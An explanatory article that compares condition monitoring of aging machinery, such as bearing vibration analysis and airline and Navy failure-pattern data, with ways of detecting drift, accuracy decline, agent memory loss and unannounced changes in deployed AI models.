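# What condition monitoring of aging machinery suggests for tracking deployed AI models

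## How machines are monitored and what can change in a deployed AI model

Condition monitoring means measuring a machine in service to find changes that indicate a developing fault. Engineers use it on rotating equipment such as pumps, motors, gearboxes and turbines, mostly by tracking vibration, temperature and the condition of the lubricating oil. A damaged bearing can vibrate more than an undamaged one for weeks or months before it seizes. An engineer who catches the change in time can order the part and schedule the repair.

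Organizations that run AI models have a related problem when a model that worked well at first gives worse, or merely different, answers some months later, though nobody meant them to change. Machine monitoring has international standards, while AI model monitoring so far has few agreed methods. Machine monitoring practice may help, depending on whether the assumptions behind each of its steps also hold for AI models.

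### The condition monitoring loop

*Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machines* (2011), a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization, lays out the usual order of work, and the 2018 edition keeps it. A single bearing in a motor-driven water pump can illustrate the steps.

Under NASA's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance Guide for Facilities and Collateral Equipment* (2008), an engineer first defines what a machine must do. For a pump, the definition has to include figures such as flow rate, pressure and efficiency, because "moving water" is too vague to show when the pump has failed. A pump that still turns but delivers too little water counts as failed. The engineer then lists the failure modes, which are the particular ways the equipment can break down. A pump and its motor can stop because of faults in the windings, bearings, shaft, impeller, controller or seals.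 Some failure modes are too unlikely or matter too little to be worth monitoring. Bearings are usually worth monitoring, since NASA reports that only 10 to 20 percent of them reach their design life.

Then the engineer asks whether the fault produces anything measurable before the failure. If it doesn't, ISO's guideline suggests other options, including scheduled maintenance, a redesign, or letting the machine run until it breaks. Bearing damage causes measurable vibration, so the engineer attaches a sensor to the bearing housing. Repeatability can matter more than absolute accuracy for following a trend, because a sensor that always reads 5 percent high still shows the trend, while errors that vary between readings obscure it. NASA therefore recommends gluing a small steel disc to the housing so that a magnetic sensor can be placed on the same spot at every visit.

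When the pump is newly installed and running well, the engineer records a baseline, a set of vibration measurements to compare with later ones. Suppose these readings average 0.10 inches per second, with a standard deviation (the typical scatter around the average) of 0.01. A common scheme in NASA's guide sets an alert at two standard deviations from the average and an alarm at three, or 0.12 and 0.13 here. Three later monthly readings are 0.11, 0.125 and 0.14, so the second crosses the alert level and the third crosses the alarm level. Before trusting either reading, the engineer checks that the sensor works and that the vibration is not coming from a nearby machine.

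An alarm does not identify the cause of a fault. NASA's guide attributes 36 percent of premature bearing failures to poor lubrication and wrongly specified bearings, 34 percent to fatigue, about 16 percent to poor installation and about 14 percent to contamination, and each needs a different remedy. Fatigue often comes from a load the designer did not plan for. In NASA's worked example, one ounce of imbalance, 12 inches from the center of a rotor turning 3,600 times a minute, adds 275 pounds of force. If the bearings were designed for a 1,000-pound rotor, their calculated life drops to 48 percent of the design figure, because the life of a ball bearing is inversely proportional to the cube of the load: (1,000/1,275)³ ≈ 0.48. A new bearing would wear out just as early unless the rotor was balanced.

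*Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023) distinguishes diagnosis, which deals with existing damage, from prognostics, which deals with future damage and predicts when a monitored item will stop doing its job. Prognostics usually produces an estimate of remaining useful life, the predicted time or usage left before an item falls below an acceptable standard. If the pump becomes unacceptable at 0.20 inches per second and its reading, now 0.14, rises by 0.015 a month, a straight-line projection gives it four months. NASA's guide gives good reason to distrust that projection, because a part's resistance to failure often drops exponentially near the end and the final break comes almost without warning. A prudent engineer therefore measures more often after the alert and schedules the repair well before the four months are up.

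After the repair, the engineer takes new readings and inspects the old bearing to check whether the diagnosis was right. The engineer then records the result in the machine's history, adjusts the alarm limits if the alarm tripped too early or too late, and resumes measuring.

### Three maintenance strategies

Many bearings do not need this much attention. Reactive maintenance, also known as running to failure, means leaving a part alone until it breaks. NASA accepts it for restroom exhaust fans and for non-critical motors under 7.5 horsepower. The agency would maintain an identical fan differently if it were used to clear smoke from a building, because the consequences of failure would be more serious.

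Preventive maintenance replaces or overhauls parts at set intervals, whatever their condition. It suits parts that wear, corrode or fatigue at a predictable age, but much less equipment does so than engineers once assumed. The loop serves condition-based maintenance, in which engineers take measurements and intervene when these show a need.

*A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (2025) charts costs falling and availability rising as an organization moves from repairing machines after they fail, to planned and condition-based maintenance, to predicting failures. NASA invested $15 million between 1995 and 1997 in a program that combined these strategies, but it warns in its guide that maintenance costs typically rise for the first two or three years, partly because better instruments find previously unknown faults. A study commissioned by NASA in 2000 put the avoided costs at between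 $26.8 million and $33.6 million, based on what breakdowns that never happened would have cost.

### What a deployed model consists of

*Monitoring AI systems* (2022) defines a model as a simplified representation of a real process, such as the weather or a bank's loan decisions. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until the model fits data from that process. The developer then deploys the model, or makes it available to real users, and the weights usually stay fixed until the next update. Some systems keep learning after deployment, so their weights keep changing.

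A deployed model differs greatly from the pump because use wears out a bearing but doesn't change the model's weights. The model answers its ten-millionth question with exactly the same weights as its first.

However, users interact with the served system, which includes the weights and everything else that produces a model's answers in use. People can change any part of that system.

| Part | What it is | How it might change |
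|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | The provider substitutes an updated model |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the operator places ahead of each user's message | Someone rewrites a sentence |
| Tools | Programs the model can call, such as a web search or a database | The search engine starts to rank pages differently |
| Serving software | The programs that load the weights, queue the requests and return the answers | An engineer installs a faster version that rounds numbers differently |
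| Hardware | The chips and machines that do the arithmetic | The provider moves traffic to another type of chip |

People outside the provider see very little of this. A customer's program sends its questions to an endpoint, the address at which a provider offers a particular model, and that address can stay the same while anything listed in the table changes. Most of these changes are also step changes, which happen all at once with no gradual warning. Only the hardware wears as a pump does. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (2020), a process guide for machine learning projects, lists the aging of the computers and of the sensors that feed a model among the reasons performance declines.

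The served system can also stay the same while changes in the world alter its inputs, the correct answers, or both.

### Data drift, concept drift and behavioral change

Data drift is a change in the inputs a model receives, compared with those it was built or tested on. If a hospital starts to serve a district with older residents, its cancer-prognosis model will receive data from patients unlike those it was trained on. *Safe AI for health and beyond* (Abroshan, Burkhart and colleagues, 2023) lists changes in patient demographics and clinical practice among the ways medical models become obsolete.

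Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (2023) gives an example from machine monitoring. An algorithm estimates a forging machine's time to failure from the number and shape of the parts it handles. The factory then changes supplier, and the slightly different raw material puts higher loads on the machine. The same number of parts in the same shapes now brings the machine closer to failure than before, but none of the algorithm's inputs reflect the change in material.

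Behavioral change is a change in what the served system does with the same inputs, whether better, worse or neutral. Suppose an airline adds an instruction to its chatbot's system prompt to keep replies short. A question about baggage that used to get a page-long answer now gets two lines, and passengers may well prefer that. Someone therefore has to judge whether a change in a model's answers is a fault, whereas a rise in a bearing's vibration is rarely an improvement.

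Authors do not use the first two terms consistently. The manufacturing paper defines concept drift as a shift in the distribution of inputs, although its forging example fits the definition above better. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020) also applies the term to changes in input patterns, whether sudden or gradual. The conference paper *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems from the Point of View of AI Ethics* (Kemell, Nurminen and Vakkuri, 2024) adopts a definition of data drift that covers only gradual changes that affect performance.

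No single measurement detects all three changes. A check on incoming data can detect the hospital's shift toward older patients without anyone knowing the correct prognoses, but it would miss the forging problem. A probe, a fixed input sent repeatedly to a model so that its responses can be compared over time, would show that the chatbot's answers had become shorter. It would miss the hospital and forging problems because those models still give the same answers to the same inputs. Ordinary software monitoring may miss all three because, as Kemell and colleagues point out, a system can function correctly in every technical sense while its model grows less accurate.

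### What NIST found about current practice

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, report AI 800-4 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency. They started with 23 papers and a draft set of monitoring categories, then held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 specialists from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the last had 157 members of a consortium that NIST runs. These figures add up to 216, though the report also gives a total of over 250 participants. The collection of papers meanwhile grew to 87, and two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme.

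The sorting produced six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether its infrastructure delivers a consistent service. Human factors monitoring covers how people and the system interact, security monitoring covers attacks and misuse, and compliance monitoring covers laws and other rules. The sixth category covers large-scale effects on society. The pump's flow rate would belong under functionality and its bearing vibration under operations. Operational monitoring, the category closest to an engineer's daily work, made up a comparatively small share of both the workshop statements and the literature. Practitioners may already have it under control, or few of them may have examined it.

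Across all the categories, participants reported a lack of trusted guidelines and standards for monitoring methods and tools. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," said one. Others asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, called for thresholds that would trigger a review, and did not know what the plan was after an anomaly was found. It was also unclear how often to measure. The pump engineer's loop includes these steps, but participants regarded them as unsettled for AI systems. Checking a diagnosis is also harder for AI. An engineer can take out the old bearing and look at it, but the correct answers needed to judge a deployed model are often late, expensive or unavailable.

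This evidence is opinions and published papers, not measurements of how often monitoring fails. NIST invited the participants to the two smaller workshops, worked from notes because it recorded none of the sessions, and included no papers released after June 2025. This is a reasonable way to find out where practitioners feel stuck.

In the NIST report, Rao and colleagues suggest that trusted methods may be missing partly because people overlook research on monitoring outside AI. They quote Kemell and colleagues on relevant research that is "simply framed differently", but the original passage is narrower. It concerns papers on AI ethics that never mention ethics, and papers on data monitoring that never mention AI. The NIST remark bears directly on machinery, though neither publication examines machine maintenance. The precedents that NIST describes come from software operations, and a workshop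 participant mentioned finance.

### Earlier comparisons with machine maintenance

Nobody appears to have published an extended comparison between condition monitoring and the monitoring of deployed AI models. The two fields often overlap, usually because engineers use machine learning to predict equipment failure, but maintaining the model itself gets less attention. *Tutorial* (2019), an introduction to safe and reliable machine learning, uses the vocabulary of reliability engineering and divides the subject into failure prevention, failure identification with monitoring, and maintenance. It describes model maintenance as a largely open area.

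Some later work resembles maintenance planning. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* advises developers to weigh the cost of updating a model against the cost of the errors an outdated one makes, and to keep a previous model ready as a fallback. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) calculates the same trade-off. Its method forecasts how well the current model and its possible successors will perform, and bases the decision to retrain on how uncertain those forecasts are. This is close to prognostics, with retraining in place of repair. The paper also notes that few others address the question directly, although the problem is widespread in industry.

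*Testing of Machine Learning Models with Limited Samples* (2022) describes the closest thing to a practical case, which is prediction software for industrial vacuum pumps. The developers retrained the model every few months and left for later the software that would detect when the model had degraded and start retraining automatically. In maintenance terms, they had the model on a preventive schedule and hoped to move it to a condition-based one.

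## Whether failure becomes more likely with age

Retraining a model every few months, as the vacuum-pump developers did, makes sense if the model gets worse with age. Airline records showed that most of the airlines' equipment did not become more likely to fail as it aged. Maintenance engineers had long believed that almost all machinery did, because parts wear, and had concluded that more frequent overhauls would make it more reliable.

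### Conditional probability of failure

To tell whether items become more likely to fail as they age, engineers use the conditional probability of failure, which is the chance that an item that has reached a certain age will fail during the next interval. They calculate it by dividing the failures in each interval by the number of items that entered it. Counting the failures each year is not enough, because the number of items still in service keeps shrinking.

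Suppose an airline installs 1,000 valves, of which 100 fail in the first year, 90 in the second and 81 in the third. The number of failures falls because fewer valves remain, not because the valves are improving. Only 900 entered the second year and 810 the third, so the conditional probability of failure, the chance that a valve working at the start of a year fails during it, was 10 percent every year. A valve that has lasted two years is as likely to fail in the next twelve months as a new one, so replacing it does not reduce the risk of failure.

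### Six patterns in airline equipment

*Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a report for the US Department of Defense, sorted United Airlines' components into six patterns by how their probability of failure changed with age.

| Pattern | Conditional probability of failure as the item ages | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| A | High at first, then steady or slowly rising, then a sharp rise (the "bathtub curve") | 4% |
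| B | Steady or slowly rising, then a sharp rise | 2% |
| C | Gradual rise throughout, with no sharp turn | 5% |
| D | Low when new, then a quick rise to a steady level | 7% |
| E | Steady at all ages | 14% |
| F | High at first, then steady or rising very slowly | 68% |

Only 6 percent of items, those in patterns A and B, had a wear-out zone, an age at which failure becomes sharply more likely. Another 5 percent, in pattern C, deteriorated gradually. For the remaining 89 percent, the probability of failure stayed level or nearly level after early life, and no age limit would have made them much more reliable. Items in patterns A and F, 72 percent of the total, had a raised risk of failure when new, which engineers call infant mortality.

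Many engineers call patterns D, E and F "random" failure. Ron Moore and Douglas Plucknette, two maintenance consultants, object to the label in Reliabilityweb's *Questioning machine repair* because a bearing that nobody lubricated fails early and looks like pattern F, though its failure had an obvious cause. They blame human error for the vast majority of these failures, judging from experience rather than measurement. "Random" is still accurate in a narrower sense, because the item's age doesn't help predict when it will fail.

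### Thirty bearings and the submarine data

Age can be a poor predictor of failure even for parts that wear out. NASA's maintenance guide describes a test in which thirty identical ball bearings were run until they failed from fatigue. The number of revolutions they lasted varied so widely that NASA concludes no replacement schedule would be effective. Fatigue builds up with use, so all the bearings were aging, but replacing them before the weakest failed would have meant discarding most of the others with much of their lives left.

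Three later studies repeated the airline analysis on other equipment. The most recent is by Tim Allen, an analyst at the US Navy's submarine maintenance planning office. His Reliabilityweb article, *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*, covers 52 types of component, from torpedo tubes to the ship's whistle. The last column below overlaps with the others because an item can fail early and also wear out.

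| Equipment | Sharp wear-out | Gradual rise | Neither | High early failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Airlines aircraft, 1968 | 6% | 5% | 89% | 72% |
| Aircraft, Broberg study, 1973 | 4% | 4% | 92% | 69% |
| US Navy surface ships, 1982 | 20% | 3% | 77% | 32% |
| US Navy submarines, about 2001 | 12% | 17% | 71% | 8% |

The general finding holds across all four, though naval equipment wears out more often, partly because seawater corrodes it. The early-failure figures are harder to compare because the Navy's failure database starts only after a new submarine finishes its post-commissioning trial period. It therefore misses many failures that an airline would have recorded.

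The results also depend on how the analyst defines aging. Allen classed a component as gradually aging only if its yearly failure rate rose by more than 0.3 percentage points a year and age explained at least a tenth of the variation. At 0.3 points a year, a failure rate takes 33 years to rise from 10 to 20 percent. Some of the 71 percent may therefore age slightly.

Analysts must also choose which events reset an item's age to zero. One of the components, a desurger, contains a rubber bladder that starts to fail much more often at 133 months. When the analysts reset the age only after planned overhauls, the desurger seemed to deteriorate gradually, because units with recently replaced bladders still counted as old. The sharp rise in failures appeared once they also reset the age after unplanned repairs.

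### Why overhauls failed and where they still help

A task force of US airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration concluded in 1961 that reliability and overhaul timing were "not necessarily directly associated topics." One reason is that a turbine or a refrigeration plant has hundreds of parts that wear at different rates, so an overhaul at any single age comes too late for some and too early for others. Overhauls also disturb working parts, and NASA warns that they can raise the overall failure rate by reintroducing early failures, known as infant mortality, into a stable system.

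Some overhauls don't restore much. The submarine analysts found an air dehydrator that did fail more often with age, but when they compared overhauled units with new ones, they saw that another overhaul would bring little improvement.

The Navy required crews to replace the hydraulic cylinders on Trident submarines' torpedo tubes every 160 months. Allen reports on Reliabilityweb that the records showed no link between the cylinders' age and their failures. Most of the recorded problems were leaks that had not yet stopped anything from working, and regular pressure and timing tests could catch these early enough for a repair. An engineer deleted the replacement rule, avoiding $2.3 million in costs over the submarines' lives. The saving is real only if the cylinders don't start to wear out at ages nobody has yet observed.

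Replacement by age still works for simple parts such as tires, brake pads and compressor blades. Before scheduling it, the Navy's planners require that the failure be related to age, that it become more likely at an identifiable age, and that a large proportion of the parts survive to that age. If a failure would endanger people and no test gives warning of it, they would rather lengthen the time between overhauls than stop scheduling them.

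### Hardware and software that age

An AI model's weights meet none of these conditions, since answering questions doesn't alter them. Other parts of the served system might.

Chips wear as current slowly displaces atoms in their wiring and charge trapped in their transistors makes the transistors harder to switch. This can cause intermittent errors and eventually failure. But NASA gives electronic equipment as the typical example of pattern F. If AI chips follow that pattern, replacing working ones at a fixed age would mostly swap proven chips for unproven ones.

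Software aging is the accumulation of errors in a program that runs for a long time without a restart. The cause is often a memory leak, in which the program keeps taking up memory without releasing it. *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems* (Cotroneo and Cukic, 2026) reports six 36-hour tests for aging in programs that serve language models, all run with the same model under steady traffic. Memory use rose slowly in every test. In the three main setups, it grew by 1.8 kilobytes an hour for the serving program vLLM on its own, 31 for a basic server without vLLM's optimizations, and 157 for an older version of vLLM running inside NVIDIA's Triton server.

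Users would not have noticed anything, because response times and throughput barely changed. Even the fastest of these leaks would take about nine months to fill a spare gigabyte (1,000,000 KB ÷ 157 KB per hour ≈ 6,400 hours). The tests were too short to reveal slower effects, and they tracked speed and errors but not answer quality.

The programs around a model may also leak memory. *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (2025) tested four applications written by language models and found that memory use rose in all of them and responses slowed in several.

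Scheduled maintenance suits this kind of aging well because a steady leak causes failure at a predictable time, and a restart clears the leak with little disruption. The Apache web server does something similar by replacing its processes after they have handled a set number of requests.

### Prediction models that lose accuracy

A model can also get worse because the world has changed since its training data was collected. Vela, Sharp and colleagues ran an early systematic test of this effect in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022). They called the effect AI aging and defined a model's age as the time since its last training.

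Their 32 datasets covered next-day weather in Basel, delays at four hospital outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 stocks. They trained four types of model on each dataset: a linear regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), gradient boosting (which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors) and a small neural network. They left out datasets with abrupt changes to see whether models decline when nothing looks wrong.

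They then simulated thousands of deployments. Each time they picked a random date, trained a model on the preceding year of data, and tested it on data from some later date. They measured the decline as a ratio of mean squared errors (MSE):

relative error = MSE at the later date ÷ MSE at training time

If a model's flight-delay predictions are typically 10 minutes off at first, its mean squared error is about 100. If they are typically 14 minutes off a year later, its mean squared error is about 200, and the relative error is 2.

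Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91 percent of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. They do not say how large an increase in error counted as degradation, though in a separate analysis they treat a model as accurate while its relative error stays below 2. The result therefore shows that decline was common in these tests, but not that it was usually serious.

How the models declined is more informative. Some got worse gradually, with error growing no faster than linearly. Others stayed accurate for a year or so and then failed quickly, much like pattern B. In some cases the median error stayed low while the spread widened, so typical predictions were still good but bad ones were much worse. Errors could also rise and fall with the seasons, even for flight delays, where the raw data showed no obvious seasonal pattern. A weather model trained on three months of data had larger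 seasonal swings in error than one trained on a full year. The time of year can matter more than age for a model with such swings.

Newer medical evidence suggests a slower decline. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland, in which models that predicted deaths in hospital stayed effective for over a year and then declined gradually.

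*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) used a better comparison to study models that predict suicide risk. It compared each old model with a "newborn" one trained in the same year as the test, whereas Vela and colleagues had compared each model with its own earlier score. If the problem becomes harder for all models, the newborn's score falls too, so the gap between the two shows only what the old model has lost with age. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who goes on to have the outcome above one who doesn't. For models trained on several years of pooled data, AUC was on average 5.1 percent below the newborn's after two years and 12.1 percent below after eight.

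Another training method lost only 5.2 percent over eight years, mainly because it started out weaker, so its slow decline is little reason to prefer it.

### Whether models decay or only their fit changes

Vela and colleagues argue that data drift cannot fully explain aging, and that its true causes lie in the models. Their best evidence is a comparison of two models trained on the same weather data. The neural network began to fail after a year of accurate predictions, while the linear regression stayed accurate throughout. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* instead attributes aging to shifts in the data.

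The weather comparison supports a weaker claim than the one Vela and colleagues make. Because a model's weights are fixed, its average error would stay the same, apart from chance, if the inputs and correct answers still came from the same process in the same proportions. A lasting rise in error therefore means that the data has changed, even if nobody can see the change. But the same change raises some models' error more than others'. Vela and colleagues are therefore right that, in practice, an engineer cannot tell which model is about to fail by watching the data alone.

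Replacing a worn bearing with an identical new one restores a pump, but loading a fresh copy of the same weights does not restore an aging model's performance, and neither does training a new model on the original data. The old model is intact but fits current conditions less well, so only newer data can help.

A model's age is a proxy for how much the world has changed since the model was trained, so it is a fair guide when that change is steady but not when it is sudden. A month-old model can become obsolete as soon as a hospital changes how it records diagnoses, while a ten-year-old model of something stable may still work perfectly. Regular retraining is a reasonable precaution when correct answers arrive too late to check the model directly, but the case for it depends on how quickly the world is changing.

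### Agents whose memory changes with use

Something closer to wear can happen in agents, which use a model to carry out tasks over many steps and often keep a memory between sessions. The model's weights stay fixed, but each session adds to or rewrites the memory, and later answers depend on it.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that simulates 50 to 200 sessions of an assistant's work and tests the assistant at intervals on facts from earlier sessions, such as a user's budget. The study compares ten memory systems and separates several ways an answer can go wrong. A memory that rewrites itself can drop a fact, a stored fact can be crowded out by similar ones, or the agent can answer with an old value after the user has changed it. The table gives the results for four of the systems, all run with the model Claude Haiku 5.5 over 50 sessions, where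 0 means no loss and 1 means total loss.

| How the agent keeps its memory | Facts lost from memory | Accuracy lost on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the raw conversations and searches them | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Writes a summary | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Consolidates its memory by rewriting it | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Lets the model manage its own notes | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

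Keeping everything preserves the facts but makes the right one harder to find, while rewriting tends to lose facts that never changed. The last row shows that an agent need not age much. But when the older GPT-4o mini managed the notes, the same design lost 76% of its facts and gave an old value for half of those that had changed.

The failures were hard to spot because, as similar entries piled up, the agent that searched raw conversations seldom admitted to not knowing and increasingly gave a value belonging to someone else. The benchmark's instruction to reply with only a value encouraged such guesses, so real agents may admit more often that they don't know. But the test was too easy in one respect, since it asked for each fact directly. When Zhu and colleagues gave the agents tasks that depended on a remembered fact, such as drafting an email to "my gym," accuracy fell further.

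Memories can also do harm without any loss of facts. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents stored preferences, such as a concern for saving money, and tested whether these changed the settings the agents chose for unrelated tools. Across eight models, the settings got worse in 38 to 83 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 12 percent when the stored memories were neutral. The researchers refined the scenarios to provoke this effect, so rates in ordinary use are probably lower. The experiment also compared kinds of memory, not ages, so it doesn't show that the problem grows over time.

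*Agent Drift* (2026) reports a more alarming figure, a median of 73 interactions before drift becomes detectable. This figure comes from a simulation, so it is weak evidence of when real agents would start to drift.

This kind of aging comes from use, as wear in a bearing does, so an agent left idle for a year would not age in this way. Clearing the agent's memory returns it to its first-day condition but also deletes everything the user wanted it to remember, whereas replacing a worn bearing loses nothing the owner wanted to keep.

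### Updates and early failures after an overhaul

Updating an AI system can introduce faults, much as overhauling a machine can. Zhu and colleagues tested this by replacing the model that managed an agent's memory at session 30 and comparing the result at session 50 with an otherwise identical run that kept the original model. Memories that stored raw conversations were unaffected. Memories that the model rewrote could degrade badly. One that Claude Haiku 4.5 had been consolidating lost a further 0.64 of its stored facts after another model took over. Even a stronger replacement could discard more than its predecessor. In other cases the replacement helped, and the notes that GPT-4o mini had been managing kept 0.21 more of their facts.

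Retraining carries similar risks. Vela and colleagues mention that training on new data can erase what a model learned earlier (catastrophic forgetting) and that results can depend on the random numbers used to start the training. They report that many high-risk industries, including healthcare, have preferred to avoid automatic retraining for such reasons.

The resemblance to infant mortality in machines is useful up to a point. Maintenance and model updates can both cause the failures they are meant to prevent, and the period just after either one deserves the closest attention. But a badly fitted bearing affects one pump, while a faulty model update can reach every user of an endpoint at once. Early machine failures also become rarer as weak units break and crews replace them, whereas a fault in a new model stays in every copy until somebody finds and fixes it.

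Unlike a mechanic, who cannot go back to a worn-out bearing, a provider can keep the previous model, run both versions on the same inputs before release, and switch back if the new one performs worse. Testing before release is a cheaper form of the trial period that removes many early failures from the Navy's ships. Customers can make the same comparison only if they know an update has happened. A provider may change a model without announcing it, which leaves customers with no date from which to count its age.

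## Measuring the machine and the model: vibration spectra and fixed probes

Customers who aren't told about an update can still look for signs of one in the model's answers. Similarly, engineers can't see a bearing while the machine runs, so they measure the vibration on the outside of the housing and work out what is happening inside.

### How often a damaged bearing knocks

A ball bearing consists of two rings, or races, with balls rolling between them and a cage that keeps the balls evenly spaced. In most machines the inner race turns with the shaft and the outer race stays still. If a small pit forms in the outer race, each ball that rolls over it causes a tiny impact. At a constant shaft speed, as Konstantin-Hansen explains in *Envelope Analysis for Diagnostics of Local Faults in Rolling Element Bearings*, an application note from the instrument maker Brüel & Kjær, the rate of these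 impacts depends only on the bearing's geometry:

outer race: f = (n/2) · fr · (1 − (d/D) cos φ)

inner race: f = (n/2) · fr · (1 + (d/D) cos φ)

Here f is the number of impacts per second, n is the number of balls, fr is the shaft speed in revolutions per second, and d is the diameter of a ball. D is the pitch diameter, the diameter of the circle through the centers of the balls. The contact angle φ is the angle at which the balls press on the races, which is zero when they press straight outward from the shaft.

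An example bearing has nine balls, each 7.94 mm across, a pitch diameter of 39.04 mm and a contact angle of zero. Its shaft turns at 1,797 revolutions per minute, or 29.95 per second. The balls travel around the bearing more slowly than the shaft turns because they roll between a moving inner race and a stationary outer race. They complete ½ × 29.95 × (1 − 7.94/39.04) ≈ 11.93 circuits a second, so the nine balls pass a pit in the outer race about 107 times a second. The inner race turns with the shaft, making 29.95 − 11.93 = 18.02 more turns a second than the balls, so they pass a pit in that race about 162 times a second.

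An engineer who finds a vibration at 107 hertz (cycles per second) in this machine therefore has good reason to suspect a fault in the outer race, while a vibration at 162 hertz suggests one in the inner race. A pit in a ball strikes both races as the ball spins, which gives about 141 hertz. Ball faults are the hardest to find because the ball may roll so that the pit touches neither race. The formulas assume that the balls roll without sliding, so a real peak may differ slightly from the calculated frequency.

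### Finding the impacts under the noise

The simplest vibration reading is the overall level, a single number for the total vibration energy across a range of frequencies. It can show that a machine is vibrating more than before, but not which part is responsible. NASA advises against relying on it alone. Engineers more often diagnose faults from a frequency spectrum, which shows how strong the vibration is at each frequency.

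Even a spectrum may not show a new fault at 107 hertz, because shafts and gears produce much stronger vibration at low frequencies. But a sharp impact shakes the housing at many frequencies at once. Repeated impacts produce peaks at multiples of their rate, here about 215 hertz, 322 hertz and up to several thousand hertz, where healthy parts are much quieter.

Envelope analysis takes advantage of this. The engineer keeps only a band of high frequencies in which the impacts dominate. The analyzer then traces the remaining signal's outline, or envelope, which rises at each impact and falls afterward, and calculates the envelope's spectrum. The method resembles counting how often someone strikes a bell by following its loudness and ignoring its pitch.

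Konstantin-Hansen demonstrates the method on an artificial signal with 40 pulses a second under much stronger noise. The pulses can't be recognized in the raw signal but stand out clearly in the envelope of a narrow band around 11,600 hertz. They also grow and shrink four times a second, to imitate a pit in the inner race that moves into and out of the heavily loaded side of the bearing once per turn of the shaft. This variation adds smaller peaks 4 hertz to either side of the main peak, a pattern typical of inner-race damage.

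The same pattern appeared in a ship with a noisy gearbox and propeller shaft. Nobody knew the type of the shaft bearings, so the analyst could not use the formulas, but an earlier fault had produced a frequency of 34 to 35 hertz. The envelope spectrum had a peak at 35.19 hertz, with smaller peaks 2.95 hertz to either side, a spacing equal to the shaft's rotation rate. This pointed to a fault in the inner race, and an inspection after the bearing was replaced confirmed the diagnosis.

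In a second case, an engineer could easily have blamed the wrong part. A worn bearing in a lathe produced peaks close to 80.81 and 142.59 hertz, the calculated frequencies for its two races. A finer measurement, which needed a recording of about half a minute, put the peaks at 79.78 and 143.61 hertz, exactly 2.5 and 4.5 times the shaft speed. Peaks at half-multiples of shaft speed are a sign of looseness, so the races were probably undamaged.

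A peak's frequency is more informative than its height. Konstantin-Hansen warns that the strength of the vibration probably depends more on the sensor's position and the machine's structure than on the severity of the fault. NASA's glued steel discs keep the sensor in the same place, but the height can still be misleading if someone alters the machine.

US Navy studies cited by NASA found that vibration monitoring detected between 76 and 92 percent of faults, with a false alarm rate of 8 percent. The method works poorly on machines that turn at less than 120 revolutions per minute, change speed, or move back and forth as a piston does. In 2008 a system with software and introductory training cost between $10,000 and $50,000.

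### Comparing a model's answers with the original's

Probe results from a language model are noisy too, because models normally generate text partly at random. Even an unchanged model gives different answers to the same question, so the customer has to compare two collections of answers and decide whether they differ by more than chance.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that does this. It measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token, a word or piece of a word. It then calculates a distance between the collections:

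distance = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B

Suppose that, on average, two answers from the original model match in 10 percent of positions, two answers from an endpoint match in 11 percent, and an original answer matches an endpoint answer in 9 percent. The distance is 0.10 + 0.11 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.03. If both sets of answers came from the same model, the distance would be close to zero. The researchers estimated how large a distance chance alone can produce by repeatedly comparing samples from the same model.

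They tried the test on models altered in ways a provider might choose. These included quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save money, and watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected a median of 77.4 percent of the alterations at a false alarm rate of 5 percent. It was much weaker against the mildest quantization.

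In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models, and each test cost less than a dollar. The answers from 11 of the endpoints differed from those of the weights Meta had published. On one task, the distance between Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B and the original was 0.03, about the same as the distance between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the original.

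Comparing an endpoint with the model's published weights can reveal that the endpoint was wrong from the day it opened, which a customer would miss by comparing it only with its own past. This works only for open-weight models. The customer also needs samples from the original model, and some methods require running it. *DiFR* (2025) describes one such method, which checks how a word chosen by the endpoint ranks against answers from a local copy, typically 100 of them. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts.

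The Gao test did less well in later work. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that it usually detected only about 5 percent of cases in which smaller models had been quantized, roughly the same as its false-alarm rate. The study also found large distances between copies of the same model, which it attributes to differences in serving software. Flagging such a difference is a false alarm for a customer who suspects that a provider has substituted a cheaper model, but a correct detection for one who wants to know whether anything in the served system has changed.

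### Log probability tracking

The text of an answer leaves out much of what a model calculates. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token it could produce, and the serving software then picks one. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. A probability of 0.5 has a log probability of −0.69, and a probability of 0.01 has −4.61. If the probability of the most likely token drops from 70 to 65 percent, the customer may need hundreds of answers to notice the change in the text, but can see it almost at once in the log probabilities.

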